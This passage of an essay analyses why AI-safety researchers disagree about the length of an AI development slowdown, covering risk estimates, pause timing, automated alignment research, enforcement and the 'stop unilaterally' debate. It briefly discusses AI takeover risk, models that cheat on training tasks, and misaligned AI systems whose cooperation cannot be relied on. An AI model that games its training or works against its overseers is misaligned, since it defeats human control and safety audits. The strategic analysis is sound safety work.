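Others want much longer. The scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, that aims for more than 25 years, and a commenter who worked on the scenario thinks heavy restrictions on computer chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter wants to use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so they can do the research better. One of the scenario's authors replied that this could hardly happen across the whole population within 30 years. If the commenter is right about the value of greater intelligence,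 returns to extra time might flatten after a decade of ordinary research and rise again a generation later.

### How dangerous AI is to begin with

People who start with a higher estimate of takeover risk need more research to reach the same target. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, whereas Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not. Cutting the risk from 60 percent to 1 percent takes 5.9 halvings, compared with 4.6 from 25 percent and 3.3 from 10 percent.

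If each extra year halved the risk, their different starting points would explain only 1.3 to 2.6 years of difference in how long they want to wait. The starting points could explain the gap between a year or two and many years only if each halving took several years, and then Amodei's two years would not reduce the risk very much.

A high starting risk is also a reason to value a short slowdown more. On the curve where risk halves every year, three months lower the risk by 9.5 percentage points for someone who starts at 60 percent and by 1.6 for someone who starts at 10 percent. A pessimist might therefore support a three-month slowdown more strongly than anyone else and still consider it far from enough.

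This changes for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, as MIRI is. If good work multiplies the odds of survival, it adds little when those odds start very low, and that alone could explain MIRI's low opinion of short slowdowns.

### A month at which stage

These slowdowns also happen at different stages of AI development. Greenblatt's three months come while Anthropic is building powerful AI. Amodei's year or two come before models reach critical capability levels. In the AI 2040 scenario, much of the ten years comes after AI has overtaken human experts.

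Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Their agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 used. Researchers could study existing models and new ones trained below that limit. Five years of research on those models may well be less useful than two years with the systems in AI 2040. Scher and colleagues could therefore ask for decades and Kokotajlo for ten years even if they agreed about how much research alignment needs.

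Some people favour a later pause for this reason, and because they expect governments to accept a longer one once the danger is more obvious. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a government that waits may pause too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as ban further training.

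The stage at which a slowdown happens cannot explain every difference. Amodei and Lifland are both talking about the near future, and Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible.

### Who does the research

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

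At that speed, a 25-year piece of research in Soares's example would take three months. If a tenth of the steps still had to happen at human speed, perhaps because people had to check them, it would take about 2.7 years. So three people who agreed on what work alignment requires might ask for three months, three years or 25 years, depending on how much of it they would trust AI to do.

Scher and colleagues would rely little on automated alignment research. They think the first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that building more capable ones to help would be dangerous. The early systems might also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get useful research out of them without their cooperation. Scher and colleagues accept that automated research might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible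 gamble.

Carlsmith concludes nearly the opposite, arguing that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so a slowdown should mainly let people do alignment research on real AI systems, with help from those systems. Carlsmith also disagrees with advocates who would largely abandon technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

If AI does most of the research, the people in charge may matter more than the length of the slowdown. One commenter would prefer a one-year pause under a safety researcher with good judgement to a three-year pause under an average head of an AI lab. The commenter expects progress to depend mainly on how capable an AI system can be while people can still trust it, and on how well they can understand its findings.

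Different levels of trust in AI labour explain much of the gap between Kokotajlo and MIRI, even if their curves for returns to extra time have the same shape. They explain less of the gap between Amodei and Lifland, because Lifland already allows for AI speeding up safety research, while calling the companies' plans for this "nebulous".

### Costs that grow with time

Someone can reject a ten-year slowdown because of its drawbacks, whatever they think ten years of research would achieve. Amodei opposes a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China agreed to pause too, but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

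Enforcement also gets harder with time because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing power. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to be slower during a pause, and thinks a large group of countries could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years. Preventing it for decades might take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

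An agreement might also collapse early, which would do more harm if research reduces risk only after reaching a distant threshold. Suppose an agreement has a 10 percent chance each year of ending before researchers finish that year's work. A ten-year agreement would then have a 35 percent chance of lasting its full term. If risk starts at 40 percent and halves with each completed year of research, the agreement would reduce it to about 7 percent on average, because it would probably survive the first few years. If research instead removed all of the risk at the end of year eight and none before then, the average would be 23 percent.

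The years after the agreement collapsed could be more dangerous than the years before it began. By then, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and a renewed race would be faster. The plan in AI 2040 therefore lets each side destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails. It suggests putting the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would not start a war.

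How much the world loses by waiting depends on what people can do with AI in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, over the next 20 years it would change the world as much as the internet did. In his team's scenario, the economy grows so fast during the slowdown that governments cap growth at one doubling a year. A long slowdown looks much more attractive to someone who expects to lose that little than to someone who imagines all progress stopping.

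A pause might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably frighten investors and bring an AI winter, a long period of low funding. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again.

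If wolajacy is right, much of the harm from a slowdown comes at the start, when investors leave. A large initial harm makes short slowdowns look bad even if research has diminishing returns. On the halving curve, a three-month slowdown reduces risk by 6.4 points. If starting any slowdown did as much harm as adding 6 points of risk, three months would barely be worthwhile, while five years would still be well worth it. Observers might easily assume that someone who favors long slowdowns for this reason believes research achieves nothing at first.

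The downsides of a slowdown grow with its length. This can explain why Amodei and Carlsmith prefer a few years to several decades, but not why Kokotajlo considers three months too short, since a three-month slowdown has the smallest downsides.

### Stopping alone or building a lead

In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a related argument with the essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop developing advanced AI even if nobody else does. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alexander's position as dividing strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make the AI safer, and release it just before less careful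 rivals catch up.

Plan A could provide years of extra research time and Plan C perhaps months. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. But Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, and that many of the futures in which people survive depend on Plan C.

That makes sense only if a few months of careful work are worth something. Mowshowitz lists four beliefs that could support SURA. One is that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, which implies a threshold that takes longer to reach than any company's lead allows. The others are that racing to build superintelligence is morally wrong, that it wastes valuable time, and that people who quit in protest help bring about a pause. These three don't depend on the shape of the returns curve. Mowshowitz is unsure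 whether alignment under Plan C is hopeless or merely difficult.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects that Plan C amounts in practice to the more openly domineering plan to win the AI race, because both tell the people who consider themselves the good side to accelerate. Accelerating also reduces research time. If a company gains a three-month lead by making dangerous AI arrive six months sooner, alignment researchers lose six months and get three back. They benefit only if each month at the end is worth more than two earlier months.

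*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, argues that careful companies should keep their lead because they can take expensive precautions and accept delays only while they are ahead. It argues that if they paused now, others would catch up and take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, a company that used up its lead in late 2026 would have none left when the danger came.

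Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) proposes that a company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else follows. Resuming would limit how much of its lead the company could lose. The staff could also use the pause to make fixes that bring quick results, so the company would gain something even if its rivals didn't pause.

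### Making the most of a short slowdown

If returns diminish, a company with three extra months should start with the safety measures it already knows about. It can copy training methods from rivals whose models cheat less, fix the training tasks that reward cheating, and retest its models on tasks unlike those they were trained on. It should also save some of the time for later models, which will bring new mistakes, some of them easy to fix.

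If there is a threshold three years away, these fixes would barely affect takeover risk. Three months of research could still help if another slowdown followed, because researchers would then need 33 more months instead of 36. They should therefore prefer work that will still be useful for later models, such as theory or building a large collection of misaligned models for measuring how often audits fail, and start with the steps that nobody can speed up later.

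A short slowdown can also be valuable because it might lead to a longer one. On the illustrative curve with a threshold near 36 months, three months of research save only 0.05 points. A 2 percent chance that those months lead to a five-year slowdown would add another 0.6 points, about twelve times as much. If the gains come early instead, the three months would save 11.8 points directly, and the same chance of an extension would add less than 0.4.

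Someone who believes in the threshold should therefore spend much of a short slowdown on whatever makes an extension more likely. Kokotajlo wants technical people to build devices that verify what data centres are doing, equipment that restricts chips to running existing models, and tools for auditing without revealing private data. Even immature audits can provide clear evidence of misbehaviour, which would also help.

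The length of an agreement can also affect whether anyone keeps it. In Carlsmith's example of two competing countries, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the other country is going slowly, rushing adds 40 points of risk, so you have a strong reason to hold back. But the 10 percent assumes a slowdown long enough to make AI much safer. If an agreement ended well before the threshold and lowered the risk only from 50 to 48 percent, rushing would add 2 points, and winning the race might seem worth that. If the safety gains come early instead, even a short agreement gives both countries a good reason to keep it.

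In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether people should put their money and effort into alignment research or into slowing AI. For donors who expect only three months of extra time, the best use of their money depends largely on why the threshold is far away. If more people could share the work, a field twelve times as large might do 36 months of it in three. If the work has to be done in sequence, the money would do more good in a campaign for a longer slowdown. If research instead brings gains early, more safety staff could make better use of even a short slowdown.

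Governments that are unsure which curve is right could negotiate a long slowdown with regular decisions about whether to continue. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to allow a long halt, even if leaders later decide a shorter one is enough. One commenter agrees that the world might need to stop for decades but isn't certain it will, and wants alignment research to advance as fast as it safely can in case the problem turns out to be easier. Carlsmith would restrain development again at each new level of capability, with clear standards for when developers may continue. If governments agreed to only three months and then needed more, they would have to negotiate again from the beginning, perhaps after companies had resumed training.
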